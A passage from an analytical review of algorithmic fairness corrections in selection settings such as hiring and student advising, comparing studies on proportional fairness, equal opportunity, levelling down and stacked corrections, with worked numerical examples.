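Bachmat and Livni Navon propose two rules that prevent this collapse. They take one of them, proportional fairness, from the theory of dividing resources and adapt it to groups. It chooses the allocation that maximises

Σ (group's share of the population) × log(group's success rate),

where a group's success rate is the fraction of its members who are qualified and get a place. The logarithm makes relative changes count: going from 5 successes to 10 is worth as much as going from 50 to 100. The rule therefore resists leaving any group with almost nothing. It also resists taking most of the successes from one group in order to add a few to another.

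For two groups of equal size and calibrated scores, proportional fairness provably keeps at least half of the qualified selections that ranking by score would achieve. For unequal groups, the guaranteed fraction is the population share of the group that loses places under the rule. In the extreme example, proportional fairness gives each group 50 posts, and the employer can expect 50.5 qualified hires, just above the guaranteed half. In the college example, it gives the same result as demographic parity and keeps 383 of the 450 qualified selections.

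Their other proposal changes the definition of equal opportunity. Ordinary equal opportunity counts all the qualified people in a group, including those the model could not have found with the places available. "Achievable" equal opportunity divides the number of qualified people selected from each group by the number who would have been selected if that group had received every place. In the college example, those maximums are 450 for the majority and 50 for the minority. Equalising the fractions gives each group 250 places and yields 250 qualified students in total.

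With m groups, this rule keeps at least 1/m of the best possible total. This is because ranking by score can never produce more than the sum of the groups' separate maximums, and splitting the places equally gives each group at least 1/m of its own maximum. The best allocation under the rule does at least as well overall as the equal split. The bound is tight, since Bachmat and Livni Navon construct a case that comes arbitrarily close to it. With two groups, an employer could therefore lose nearly half of its qualified hires.

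The loss is smaller in less extreme cases. In one of the paper's simulations, two equally large groups have about 23 positive cases per 10,000 people, and there are places for 1 per cent of the population. Ranking by score finds about 1.6 of the 23 and gives every place to the group for which there is better information. Proportional fairness splits the places about evenly and finds 1.3. Equal opportunity gives nearly three quarters of the places to the other group and finds 1.1, about 30 per cent fewer than ranking by score. The score distributions are invented, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but do not estimate the loss for any employer.

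Rastogi and Joachims nevertheless defend equal opportunity in this setting, arguing that it reproduces a lottery in which qualified people from both groups have the same chance. Their ranking method aims to keep those chances close at every point down the list. The main difference is that they use the scores only to decide whom a human reviews first. In the college example, reviewing students in order of score would take about 560 reviews to find 500 qualified students, while finding the same share of qualified people in each group would take about 1,300. All 500 admitted students would still be qualified, but the college would spend more staff time on reviews.

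Extra reviews also produce information about minority applicants, which could improve the next model. But the argument assumes that reviewers judge qualification without error or bias, and that the college can keep reviewing until it fills its places. An employer that can interview only 35 applicants is closer to the case Bachmat and Livni Navon analyse.

### When equal selection rates improve quality

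So far, every departure from the ranking by score has had a cost. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, show that the opposite can happen. In their model, both groups have the same distribution of true quality, W, but the employer sees only an estimate:

estimate = W + noise.

The noise averages zero in both groups, so the estimates are unbiased, but the noise is larger in one group. This might happen when an employer assesses applicants from unfamiliar schools.

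An employer who selects fewer than half of all applicants by taking the highest estimates picks too many people from the noisy group. Larger errors produce more very high estimates, many of them by luck. Equal selection rates, or demographic parity, replace some of the people picked from the noisy group with applicants whose high estimates are more reliable. Emelianov and colleagues prove that in this model demographic parity raises the average quality of the people selected, unless the employer selects exactly half of the applicants, in which case it makes no difference.

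An employer who knows the size of the noise can do better still by adjusting each estimate. If true quality has mean μ and variance η², and the noise in the applicant's group has variance σ², the expected quality is

η²/(η² + σ²) × estimate + σ²/(η² + σ²) × μ.

The noisier the estimate, the closer the expected quality is to the average. Suppose μ and η are 1, and the standard deviation of the noise is 3 in one group and 0.2 in the other, values that Emelianov and colleagues use in their figures. An applicant with an estimate of 4 then has an expected quality of 1.3 in the noisier group and 3.9 in the other.

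The next table applies these values to an employer that selects 10 per cent of all applicants, where 40 per cent of applicants belong to the noisy group.

| Selection rule | Noisy group selected | Other group selected | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw estimates | 23% | 1% | 1.57 |
| Equal selection rates | 10% | 10% | 2.25 |
| Highest expected quality | 0.1% | 17% | 2.47 |

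Hiring from each group at equal rates raises the quality of hires considerably compared with choosing applicants by raw estimates, but lowers it compared with choosing them by estimates adjusted for uncertainty. Without the equal-rate requirement, the two kinds of estimate also favour opposite groups. If an employer has little experience with a minority and adjusts correctly for its uncertainty, it will pass over nearly all minority applicants, even though they are as good on average as everyone else.

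The extended paper limits the cost of equal rates in that case. Let p be the noisy group's share of applicants and ν the ratio of the standard deviations of the two groups' estimates. If the estimates are unbiased, average quality is the same in both groups and not negative, and the employer selects at most half of the applicants, then

best quality / quality with equal rates ≤ 1 + p(ν − 1)/(p + (1 − p)ν).

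The right side stays below 1/(1 − p) however large ν becomes, so if the noisy group is a minority, the best selection is less than twice as good as one with equal rates. In the table above, it is only 1.1 times as good.

The gain over raw estimates is less certain when the groups differ in more than noise. Emelianov and colleagues show that demographic parity can lower quality over a range of selection rates if estimates are biased against one group or true quality differs between groups. They also tested demographic parity on the 2009 entrance exam scores of 384,977 applicants to elite Indian engineering colleges, among whom men scored higher on average. The researchers treated the recorded score as true quality and added artificial noise, with more for women in most versions. Demographic parity raised the average quality of a small selection by up to about 20 per cent when the women's noise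 was much larger, but lowered quality by about 2 per cent when the noise was similar for both groups. Because the researchers assumed the difference in noise, the test does not show how often employers face such a difference.

### Why the conclusions differ

Bachmat and Livni Navon assume that scores are calibrated, so a score of 0.1 means a one-in-ten chance of being qualified, whichever group the applicant belongs to. Ranking by score therefore gives the largest expected number of qualified hires. In the work of Emelianov and colleagues, demographic parity benefits an employer who uses raw estimates, which overstate the quality of high scorers in the noisy group. Selecting from both groups at equal rates partly corrects that error. Once the employer adjusts the estimates, the error is gone, and both papers find that fairness requirements then reduce the quality of hires.

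Demographic parity gives each group posts in proportion to its size, so the group the employer knows more about always keeps its share. Equal opportunity guarantees no minimum share, and it can move nearly every post to the group the employer knows least about. In the extreme illustration with 100 posts, demographic parity would give each group 50 posts and result in 50.5 qualified hires, while equal opportunity would result in about two.

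An employer can check whether its scores are comparable across groups. If 60 per cent of the applicants with a score of 0.6 turn out to be qualified in one group but only 40 per cent in the other, the scores are not comparable, and equal rates might improve the hires. If the percentages match at every score, equal rates will probably mean fewer qualified hires, as judged by the employer's own labels. The employer needs outcomes for enough people in both groups, and these are hardest to get for the group it rarely hires.

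### Equal rates in the pool and unequal rates at the end

Employers usually learn more about applicants at a later stage of hiring. Emelianov and colleagues extend their model to a process in which the employer forms a pool from the noisy estimates, then observes true quality and hires the best. With final hires fixed at 10 per cent of applicants, selecting each group into the pool at the same rate improved the quality of the hires by up to 40 per cent when the pool was only slightly larger than the number of posts. With pools of roughly 20 to 50 per cent of applicants, it reduced quality by no more than 2 per cent, because the second stage could correct most of the first stage's errors.

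With larger pools, equal rates in the pool can widen the gap in final selection rates. With the same noise values as before and a pool of 30 per cent of applicants, the rates are approximately as follows.

| First stage | Noisy group: pool, then hired | Other group: pool, then hired |
|---|---|---|
| Highest raw estimates | 41%, then 7% | 23%, then 12% |
| Equal selection rates | 30%, then 6% | 30%, then 13% |

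Without a correction, the noisy group has the higher rate in the pool but the lower rate among the hires. Many of its best people had estimates that were too low and never reached the second stage, while many who did reach it had estimates that were too high. The group's extra places in the pool partly made up for this. A correction that equalises the pool takes those places away. It closes an 18-point gap in the pool but lowers the ratio of the two final selection rates from about 0.6 to 0.5, which an analyst who looked only at the pool would miss.

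The employer could avoid this by requiring equal rates at the second stage as well. In their 2019 paper on multistage selection, Emelianov and colleagues call a process locally fair if it meets the requirement at every stage, and globally fair if the final selection meets it. Local fairness guarantees global fairness but restricts the employer more. On versions of three standard data sets (Adult Income, COMPAS and German credit records), with final selection fixed at 30 per cent, the best globally fair process reached up to 1.6 times the precision of the best locally fair one.

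The difference was usually smaller when the employer could see people's group from the start. When the employer could see it only at the second stage, a globally fair process could use that stage to compensate for an unequal first one, while a locally fair process had to be cautious from the beginning. But under global fairness, the first-stage gap in selection rates sometimes reached 60 percentage points. The calculations assume that the employer knows exactly how applicants' features relate to their qualifications, which no real employer does.

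## Experiments on single corrections and the number of people selected

The calculations above fix the number of hires in advance, but most experiments on fairness corrections do not. Researchers apply a correction to a public data set, let the model approve any number of people, and report its accuracy and the remaining gap between groups. Because the number approved can vary, these experiments cannot show who would be hired, but they do show how much a single correction changes the number of people selected and whether the gap shrinks because one group gains or the other loses.

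### Seven corrections on five data sets

Goethals and colleagues tested seven corrections on Adult Income, the Dutch census, COMPAS, a survey of US law students that records who passed the bar exam, and the mathematics results of 649 Portuguese pupils. They used the same small neural network for every test and left each correction at its default settings. Four were Feldman and colleagues' data edit, reject option classification, separate thresholds for each group, and random flips meant to equalise error rates. Two others act during training. Adversarial debiasing trains the model against a second model trained to predict each person's group, and the meta fair classifier takes a chosen fairness measure as part of its input. The seventh, learned fair representations, re-encodes the data to remove information about group membership while keeping as much other information as possible.

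On Adult Income, where 23.9 per cent of people have the positive label, the uncorrected model approved 24.7 per cent. One correction cut this to 0.5 per cent and another raised it to 39.3 per cent. The paper doesn't report approval rates for each sex, but readers can estimate them from the overall rates and parity differences, since women make up about a third of the data set.

| Correction | All approved | Men (approx.) | Women (approx.) | Parity difference | Accuracy |
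|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 33.3% | 7.3% | 26.0 points | 80.6% |
| Learned fair representations | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5 points | 76.6% |
| Feldman's data edit | 17.4% | 22.8% | 6.4% | 16.4 points | 82.5% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 16.1% | 19.1% | 10.1% | 9.0 points | 82.0% |
| Meta fair classifier | 17.8% | 22.4% | 8.5% | 13.9 points | 81.0% |
| Reject option classification | 39.3% | 41.1% | 35.6% | 5.5 points | 72.8% |
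| Random flips | 15.1% | 16.6% | 12.0% | 4.6 points | 77.0% |
| Separate thresholds | 16.7% | 16.9% | 16.4% | 0.5 points | 79.3% |

Learned fair representations and separate thresholds both produce a parity difference of half a percentage point. Separate thresholds give men and women nearly the same approval rate. Learned fair representations reject almost everyone, so the difference could not have exceeded about 0.75 points even if every approved person had been a man. Allowing for rounding in the published figures, the parity ratio (women's approval rate divided by men's) was between 0.13 and 0.36 with learned fair representations. It was 0.22 under the uncorrected model, so the correction may not have improved women's chances relative to men's.

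Reject option classification narrowed the gap between men's and women's approval rates by approving more people of both sexes. Feldman's edit reduced the parity difference by almost ten points, but it approved fewer women as well as fewer men. The other four corrections raised women's approval rate and lowered men's, but each also reduced the total number of people approved by more than a quarter.

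On the Dutch census data, where the favourable label is a prestigious occupation, the uncorrected model approved 41.6 per cent of people. The meta fair classifier approved 20.3 per cent and Feldman's edit 58.6 per cent, and both widened the gap between men and women. Learned fair representations approved everyone, so the parity difference was zero.

The extreme results partly reflect the default settings, since a practitioner who saw a model reject 99.5 per cent of applicants would change something. Goethals and colleagues say that a fair comparison of the methods would need more data sets, more kinds of model and proper tuning. Their equal-opportunity figures also look unreliable. A model that approves everyone approves all the qualified people in both groups, so the equal-opportunity difference must be zero, but the results table gives −0.315 for that case in the Dutch data.

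### Accuracy at different approval rates

Benchmark studies usually compare corrections on accuracy and a fairness measure. Goethals and colleagues argue that these comparisons are invalid when the approval rates differ, because accuracy then depends on how many people a model approves as well as on how well it tells them apart. A simple limit shows the size of the problem:

share of wrong decisions ≥ |overall approval rate − label base rate|.

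Reject option classification approved 39.3 per cent of people in Adult Income, where 23.9 per cent have the favourable label, so at least 15.4 per cent of its decisions must be wrong, however well it ranks people. Its accuracy was 72.8 per cent. Learned fair representations were more accurate, at 76.6 per cent, but rejecting everyone would have achieved 76.1 per cent, and the method's scores ranked people within each sex no better than chance.

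The paper's remedy is to compare the scores first and then set thresholds that suit both the fairness requirement and the number of places. It recommends comparing them by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen qualified person has a higher score than a randomly chosen unqualified one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. On Adult Income, reject option classification keeps the uncorrected model's AUC of 0.843 because it doesn't change the scores, while learned fair representations lower it to 0.623 overall and to about 0.5 within each sex. Comparing the two methods by accuracy had given the opposite result.

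The AUC is still a rough guide for an employer with few posts, because it counts every pair of qualified and unqualified people, including those too far down the list to be interviewed. The number of qualified people among the top 35 would be a more direct measure of what matters to the employer. Both measures assume that the labels are correct. Goethals and colleagues make that assumption and admit that it is awkward for demographic parity, because if the labels are right, it is unclear why a model should depart from them unless law or policy requires it.

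### Changes in order within each group

An employer who sorts the pool by score also needs to know whether a correction has changed the order of people within a group. On a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order), adversarial debiasing scored 0.78 for women and 0.81 for men in the Adult Income data. The meta fair classifier scored 0.64 and 0.66. Learned fair representations scored close to zero for both women and men, so the new order was almost unrelated to the old one.

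Corrections that reorder people within a group can make the ranking more accurate. After adversarial debiasing, the AUC rose from 0.811 to 0.834 among women and from 0.826 to 0.843 among men. The strangest result came from the law school data, where the meta fair classifier nearly reversed the order in both groups and its AUC fell to 0.122. Goethals and colleagues take this as a sign of how random such effects can be. But a swapped label in the software seems a likelier cause, because reversing the ranking would give an AUC of 0.878, almost equal to the uncorrected model's 0.882.

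The paper also gives a theoretical test of when reordering makes sense. Suppose biased data lower every woman's score by a tenth but keep the women in the right order. The best fair decision then keeps that order and uses two thresholds, for example 0.5 for men and 0.45 for women. Reordering can help only if the bias also distorts the order within a group, for instance by lowering mothers' scores more than other women's. Most corrections reorder people without any such stated assumption.

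Using a separate threshold for each of the two groups also has a practical advantage, because the employer can move both until the number of approvals matches the number of posts. However, the law may forbid different thresholds, or the employer may not know who belongs to which group. Goethals and colleagues accept that correcting the data or the training may then be preferable, even if it ranks people less well.

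### Gains and losses across eight corrections

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment to examine directly which groups gain and which lose. They tested eight corrections on 44 tasks. Each task combines a data set, one of four kinds of model, and either a single group attribute, such as sex (32 tasks), or two attributes together (12 tasks). They ran every correction 20 times on each task and counted a change only if it was statistically significant.

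Eight corrections on 32 single-attribute tasks give 256 combinations.

| Change in positive prediction rate | Disadvantaged group | Advantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 64.1% | 7.4% |
| No significant change | 32.8% | 40.6% |
| Fell | 3.1% | 52.0% |

In tasks with two attributes, the most and least favoured of the four groups followed the same pattern. The most favoured group lost approvals in 49 per cent of combinations, and the least favoured gained them in 68 per cent. The second most favoured group gained approvals about as often as it lost them.

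The two groups' gains and losses did not cancel out, although Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off. Adversarial debiasing lowered the advantaged group's rate by 2.6 points on average and raised the disadvantaged group's by only 0.6. FairSMOTE, which adds synthetic examples to the training data, also lowered the advantaged group's rate by 2.6 points but raised the disadvantaged group's by 4.9. Gains and losses did not have to match because the total number of people selected could change. The term describes the usual direction of the changes, but the advantaged group had no significant loss in almost half of the combinations.

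### Correcting only one group's decisions

Chen and colleagues then asked whether the advantaged group had to lose at all. They used MirrorFair, a correction that trains one model on the original data and another on an altered copy, and combines their predictions. They applied it only to the disadvantaged group and kept the original predictions for everyone else.

Under the single correction, the disadvantaged group did as well as under the full correction in 31 of the 32 single-attribute tasks and slightly better in one. The advantaged group had a higher approval rate than under the full correction in 19 tasks, and accuracy did not differ significantly in 28. But the gap between the groups was larger in 16 tasks, because the advantaged group's approval rate was no longer lowered to match the other group's.

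The one-sided correction raised the overall positive prediction rate by 3.3 percentage points on average, compared with 2.3 points for the full version. Chen and colleagues describe the difference as a marginal increase of about 1 per cent in resources, but an employer whose budget matched the uncorrected model would face the full 3.3-point increase. The uncorrected models approved on average 48.9 per cent of the advantaged group and 34.8 per cent of the disadvantaged group, so the number of people approved grew by between 7 and 9.5 per cent.

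When the total number of hires is fixed, any places women gain must come from men. In an example with 419 places, the uncorrected model approves 245 of 500 men and 174 of 500 women. The one-sided correction changes no decisions about men but adds 33 women, which makes a pool of 452. If the employer draws lots for the 419 places, it can expect to select 227 men and 192 women, or 18 fewer men and 18 more women than without the correction. If it selects by original score instead, the 33 added women are removed again. Women can gain places without men losing any only if the employer can fund the 33 extra places.

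### Why accurate corrections level down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to losses that help nobody. They imagine a system that predicts the risk of lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. A hospital can change the least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk", which finds more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary check-ups. If a gap remains, the hospital can also change uncertain "high risk" predictions for white patients to "low risk". This second step, called levelling down, makes the detection rates match only by missing more cancers among white patients, and it leaves no Black patient better off.

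This happens because parity requirements make the groups' rates equal without specifying what the shared rate should be. Developers set it by choosing the most accurate model that meets the requirement. Changing the least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least, and these include decisions about people just above the threshold in the advantaged group and just below it in the disadvantaged group.

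Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, the scores are calibrated, and the threshold is 0.5. The model approves 100 more men than women, and each group has 100 people for every 0.1 of score near the threshold.

| Way of closing the gap | Scores affected | Expected loss of correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Approve 100 more women | 0.40 to 0.50 | 10 |
| Approve 50 more women and reject 50 men | 0.45 to 0.55 | 5 |

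The 100 women have an average score of 0.45, so approving them is right 45 per cent of the time and rejecting them is right 55 per cent of the time. Approving all of them therefore results in ten fewer correct decisions. Approving 50 women and rejecting 50 men instead affects only people with scores closer to 0.5, and results in five fewer. A method that maximises accuracy will thus reject the 50 men even when there are enough posts for everyone. When the number of posts is fixed, however, the 50 women need the men's places.

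Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. In both, the gap narrowed because the disadvantaged group's rate rose and the advantaged group's fell. They also cite computer vision research in which most corrections lowered the detection rate for every group.

Chen and colleagues present their results as contrary to levelling down because the disadvantaged group usually gained. But they use the term only when every group loses, whereas Mittelstadt and colleagues also use it when only the advantaged group suffers an avoidable loss. Under that broader definition, the one-sided test supports the levelling-down argument. The disadvantaged group kept its gains when the advantaged group's decisions were left unchanged, so the advantaged group's losses under the full correction had mainly made the two rates more equal.

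Mittelstadt and colleagues propose an alternative called "levelling up", in which the developer sets a minimum approval rate for every group. On the Adult Income dataset, they raised women's rate to men's without lowering men's, but this reduced accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did. Chen and colleagues tested a similar rule, which lowered the disadvantaged group's threshold until the rates matched. It was less accurate than MirrorFair in 24 of 32 tasks.

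Levelling up also requires selecting more people. In the Adult Income results of Goethals and colleagues, raising women's approval rate from 7.3 to 33.3 per cent would raise the overall rate from 24.7 to 33.3 per cent, an increase of about a third. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that resources may be limited and that models do not account for "how big the pie is". They suggest increasing the resources, for example by paying for more cancer screening. An employer can sometimes add interviews, but it will rarely add a third more posts to level up.

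### Limited places with student advisers

The benchmark tasks have no limit on how many people can be approved. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied a setting with a real limit in *Fairness Theatre*, the time of student advisers at a public college in Ontario. The college buys a system that predicts at enrolment whether students will complete their programmes, and advisers contact the students who are predicted not to. A positive prediction means expected success, so the scarce resource goes to people with negative predictions, whereas in hiring it goes to people with positive ones.

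The researchers could not alter the vendor's system, so they built a substitute from 168,550 student records and changed only its outputs. They tested six corrections on 42,138 students whose records they had not used for training. Readers can use the published group sizes and approval rates to calculate how many students each correction would send to the advisers.

| Correction | Students flagged, correcting for residency | Students flagged, correcting for gender |
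|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| One retuned threshold for everyone | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Separate recalibration for each group | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| Reject option classification | 19.9% | 21.6% |
| Flips based on a "bias score" | 17.8% | 6.2% |
| Replacement predictions from a second model | 16.0% | 17.7% |
| Group thresholds aiming at 50% positive | 54.4% | 51.7% |

McConvey and colleagues reject the last correction as unworkable because advisers could not see half of all students. But they chose the 50 per cent target themselves, and a target near 80 per cent would have produced a list close to the original length. They judge that flagging 8 to 25 per cent of students, the range of the model's own rates in different groups, is in line with typical advising capacity. They did not count the available appointments or limit the number of students the corrections could flag.

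A correction can satisfy a fairness measure by shortening the list, as the flips based on a bias score did. Among students who succeeded, the method narrowed the gap between the shares of men and women whose success the model predicted from 3.5 points to 0.3. It did so by predicting success for nearly everyone, which took about 4,850 students off the advisers' list. According to the published error rates, roughly 3,400 of them, or seven in ten, did not complete their programmes. The paper's title refers to cases like this, where the figures on a dashboard improve but students become less likely to get help.

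Two other corrections widened the gap they were meant to close. Before any correction, the model predicted success for 91.6 per cent of international students and 75.6 per cent of domestic students. The researchers' versions of reject option classification and the second-model method both treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one, so they changed predictions in favour of international students. The gap grew from 16 points to about 21 under reject option classification and about 20 under the second-model method. Under the second-model method, the share of unsuccessful international students for whom the model wrongly predicted success rose from 56 to 77 per cent, and those students would have been missing from the advisers' list.

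When the researchers set both methods to treat the group with the lower positive rate as disadvantaged, reject option classification cut the gap to about 9 points. The second-model method changed nothing, because its remaining steps worked only for a minority. Even this choice of group is debatable in a college, where a student with a positive prediction avoids the stigma of a warning but also misses out on an adviser's help. A job applicant has no such reason to prefer a negative prediction.

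### From benchmark tasks to a shortlist

None of these studies used hiring decisions. Their labels record income, occupation, reoffending, credit, health care use, exam results and similar outcomes, and in most cases one person can have a favourable label without anyone else losing one. The students in McConvey's study do compete for advisers' time, but the researchers used past records and did not observe whom the advisers contacted or whether the contact helped.

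The approval rates are also much higher than those in recruitment. The uncorrected models of Chen and colleagues approved between a third and a half of each group on average, whereas the Fortune 500 firm studied by Li and colleagues interviews about 5 per cent of applicants. If reject option classification approved as large a share of applicants as it did on Adult Income, an employer with room for 5 per cent would have to cut seven of every eight people approved, and cutting them by score would undo the correction.

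## Experiments that stack two or three corrections

A developer who has edited the training data may still find a gap in the model's approvals, and may then also constrain the training or adjust the outputs. The usual argument for stacking corrections is that bias can enter a model at several points, so a single repair may miss some of it. Ghai and colleagues tested this idea in 2022, and the warning about a third correction comes from their results.

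### Sixty versions of one model

The experiment used nine corrections from the AI Fairness 360 toolkit.

| Stage | Corrections |
|---|---|
| Data | Feldman's data edit; Optimized Preprocessing, which changes the data to reduce group differences while limiting the distortion |
| Training | Agarwal's method; a grid-search variant that returns one model instead of a mixture; Prejudice Remover, which penalises dependence on group membership; the Gerry Fair classifier, which trains a model against an auditor that looks for unfairness |
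| Outputs | Reject option classification; random flips that equalise error rates; a variant of the flips that works on calibrated scores |

Each version of the model used one correction or none at each stage, which gives 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 versions. One had no corrections, nine had one, 26 had two and 24 had three. The output of each correction became the input of the next. The underlying model was always logistic regression, and every correction ran at its default settings.

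Ghai and colleagues ran their experiments on Adult Income, COMPAS, the German credit records and a Portuguese bank's marketing data, where the favourable outcome is a client buying a term deposit. They split each data set at random three times, each time training on 70 per cent of the records and testing on the rest.

Without correction, the models approved 34 per cent of the disadvantaged group on average and 46 per cent of the advantaged group. The overall approval rate rose by one point with one correction, two points with two and seven points with three. The rates for two corrections in the next table are estimates that assume the overall rate lies midway between the two groups' rates.

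| Corrections | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Gap | Change in overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 34% | 12 points | – |
| Two | about 44.5% | about 39.5% | 5 points | +2 points |
| Three | 50% | 44% | 6 points | +7 points |

Two corrections narrowed the gap mostly by raising the disadvantaged group's rate. Adding a third raised both groups' rates by about five points and barely changed the gap. Ghai and colleagues therefore advise caution about a third correction, especially in settings like hiring, where the number of favourable outcomes is fixed. If a fixed number of posts were filled by lottery, the third correction would enlarge the pool but hardly change each group's expected share of the posts.

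### Accuracy, errors and two readings

Accuracy and F1 both fell as the number of corrections grew. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of qualified people whom the model approves. With three corrections instead of none, F1 dropped from 69 to 61 per cent for the advantaged group and from 63 to 49 per cent for the disadvantaged group. The F1 gap between the groups grew from 6 to 12 points, while the accuracy gap stayed at about 3 points.

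Ghai and colleagues also compared the averages for two and three corrections on each measure and data set. Three corrections gave better fairness scores in half of the comparisons and worse accuracy or F1 in 75 per cent. The researchers take this as a hint that developers should usually stop at two. However, the 75 per cent is weak evidence because it represents only six of eight comparisons (two measures on four data sets).

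Corrections were more likely to raise the share of qualified people rejected in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged group. They were more likely to raise the share of unqualified people approved in the disadvantaged group. Both tendencies grew stronger as corrections accumulated. On Adult Income, 13 versions narrowed the gap between the shares of high-income men and women whom the model wrongly rejected. Ten of them raised that share for at least one sex, and only three lowered it for both.

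The paper gives two interpretations of these results, depending on the aim. If the aim is a model that fits the data equally well for everyone, many corrections are counterproductive, and stacking them makes matters worse. For correcting historical injustice, narrowing the gap in approvals matters more than losing accuracy measured against the labels, because the labels reflect past bias.

Ghai and colleagues also conclude that stacking makes a model more likely to combine a high F1 with a small gap. Their evidence is that the rank correlation between F1 and the parity difference fell from 0.68 without corrections to 0.26 with one, 0.11 with two and −0.06 with three. But the 0.68 comes from only 12 runs of the same uncorrected model, three on each data set. It mainly reflects the fact that the data sets on which the model scored well also had large gaps. The runs with corrections differ in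 method as well as in data, and that extra variation alone could weaken the correlation.

### Averages over very different combinations

The paper reports approval rates only as averages by number of corrections, and the mix of corrections changes with the number. Reject option classification is one of the nine single corrections, but it appears in 6 of the 26 pairs and 8 of the 24 triples. In the single-correction tests by Goethals and colleagues, it raised the approval rate on Adult Income by about 15 points. If it did so on every data set, whatever came before it, and no other correction changed the number of approvals, the average would rise by 1.7 points with one correction, 3.5 with two and 5 with three. Reject option classification would account for the whole increase, and a developer who added a different correction as the third step would see none.

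A direct test of the warning would compare each triple of corrections with the three pairs it contains, on the same data. With 24 triples and four data sets, that is 288 comparisons.

Performance depended on which corrections were combined. Feldman's edit followed by Agarwal's method and reject option classification had the best F1 score of all 60 versions and the fourth-best accuracy. Across all measures, Optimized Preprocessing followed by the Gerry Fair classifier and reject option classification appeared in the top ten most often. When random flips replaced reject option classification, that combination appeared in the bottom ten most often.

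Part of the reason may be that the corrections pursue different aims. The random flips equalise error rates, so the model approves the same share of qualified people in each group and the same share of unqualified people. When the label base rates differ, equal error rates leave a gap in approvals:

parity difference = (share of qualified approved − share of unqualified approved) × difference in label base rates.

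The invented employer's labels mark 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women as qualified. A model that approved 70 per cent of the qualified and 10 per cent of the unqualified in both groups would therefore approve 28 per cent of men and 22 per cent of women. If an earlier correction had equalised approval rates, the flips would open a new gap of six percentage points.

The formula also implies that a gap can shrink because the model is worse at telling the qualified from the unqualified. A model that approved 50 per cent of the qualified and 45 per cent of the unqualified would have a gap of only half a point. This may explain why the version with the smallest parity difference of all 60, the combination ending in random flips just described, ranked 56th for accuracy. Four versions had a larger parity difference than the uncorrected model, and all four ended with the calibrated variant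 of the flips.

### A possible artefact

Ghai and colleagues mention runtime problems with Optimized Preprocessing on the bank data but do not say whether those runs eventually finished. If they did not, the reported rise in approvals could be partly an artefact of the missing runs. The bank data have few favourable outcomes, so leaving these runs out would remove low approval rates from the averages. It would remove more of them as the number of corrections grew, because Optimized Preprocessing is one of the nine single corrections but appears in 7 of the 26 pairs and 12 of the 24 triples.

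The size of this effect depends on the approval rate in each data set. Suppose the rates are 20 per cent for Adult Income, 75 for German credit, 57 for COMPAS and 8 for the bank. These figures are invented, chosen to average 40, midway between the published group rates. Suppose also that no correction changes anyone's result. The table averages all the results that remain, counting each version once per data set.

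| Corrections | Results with the bank runs missing | Average approval rate | Rise from missing runs | Published rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 40.0% | – | – |
| One | 35 | 40.9% | 0.9 points | 1 point |
| Two | 97 | 42.3% | 2.3 points | 2 points |
| Three | 84 | 44.6% | 4.6 points | 7 points |

In general, if M is the average rate over the four data sets, b the rate in the bank data and s the share of versions that use Optimized Preprocessing, the missing runs raise the average by

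s(M − b) / (4 − s).

For triples, s is one half. With M at 40 per cent, the rise could not exceed 5.7 points even if the models approved nobody in the bank data. Missing runs could therefore explain all of the published rise with one or two corrections, but not all of it with three.

The published rankings offer some evidence that the versions with Optimized Preprocessing lack bank results. Predicting "no" for nearly everyone gives high accuracy and a poor F1 on the bank data, so versions without bank results should rank too low on accuracy and too high on F1. Of the 60 versions, 20 use Optimized Preprocessing. None of these is in the top ten for accuracy and six are in the bottom ten, while four are in the top ten for F1. But the correction could also produce this pattern by approving more people and lowering accuracy as a result. The paper also describes a full table of 60 rows for each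 data set, which suggests that the runs did finish.

The artefact is therefore only a possibility. It would also disappear if the averages weighted each data set equally, no matter how many runs were missing. Ghai and colleagues have published their experimental data, so counting the bank results that involve Optimized Preprocessing would settle the first part of the question.

### What the experiment leaves open

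None of the four data sets concerns hiring, and the experiment never limited the number of people a model could approve. The warning about a fixed number of places is an inference from the larger pool. Another weakness is that the corrections used default settings, whereas a developer could tune each correction to the output of the one before it.

Three random splits is also a small number. In *Searching for Fairer Machine Learning Ensembles*, Feffer, Hirzel and colleagues tested eight corrections on 13 data sets and repeated each test over 15 train-and-test splits. They measured how much the parity ratio varied between splits and rescaled the result for comparison across data sets. Corrected models were fairer on average, but their parity ratios varied more. The variation averaged 0.18 for uncorrected models, 0.38 after data corrections, 0.44 after training corrections and 0.24 after an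 output correction. Bagging, which trains many copies of a model on resampled data and combines their predictions, cut the variation to 0.19 for data corrections, 0.28 for training corrections and 0.08 for the output correction.

Instability matters more for the German credit records, where a 30 per cent test set has only 300 people. An average over three splits can hide large swings between them, and an employer would use only one trained model.

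Feffer and colleagues' software allows corrections at several points at once, but they did not test these combinations because they considered them less interesting. Little research has directly followed up on the work of Ghai and colleagues, which has six citations in the Scopus database according to their university's research portal.

### Three corrections on Irish health data

Kennedy, Farayola and colleagues (2025) provide a closer parallel in *Intersectional Fairness in Healthcare AI*. They tested a combination of three corrections, and all its parts, on 376,357 records from a healthcare organisation in Ireland, using a model that predicts which members will express dissatisfaction. The corrections were Feldman's data edit, Agarwal's training method and an output correction that equalises error rates. The researchers combined race, sex and age into ten groups and compared nine of them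 with white men aged 65 and over. Farayola and others had earlier used the same combination in predicting reoffending and, by Kennedy and colleagues' account, found better fairness on several measures with little loss of accuracy.

The paper gives each group's parity difference and parity ratio relative to older white men, and readers can recover the approval rates from them:

rate of older white men = parity difference / (parity ratio − 1).

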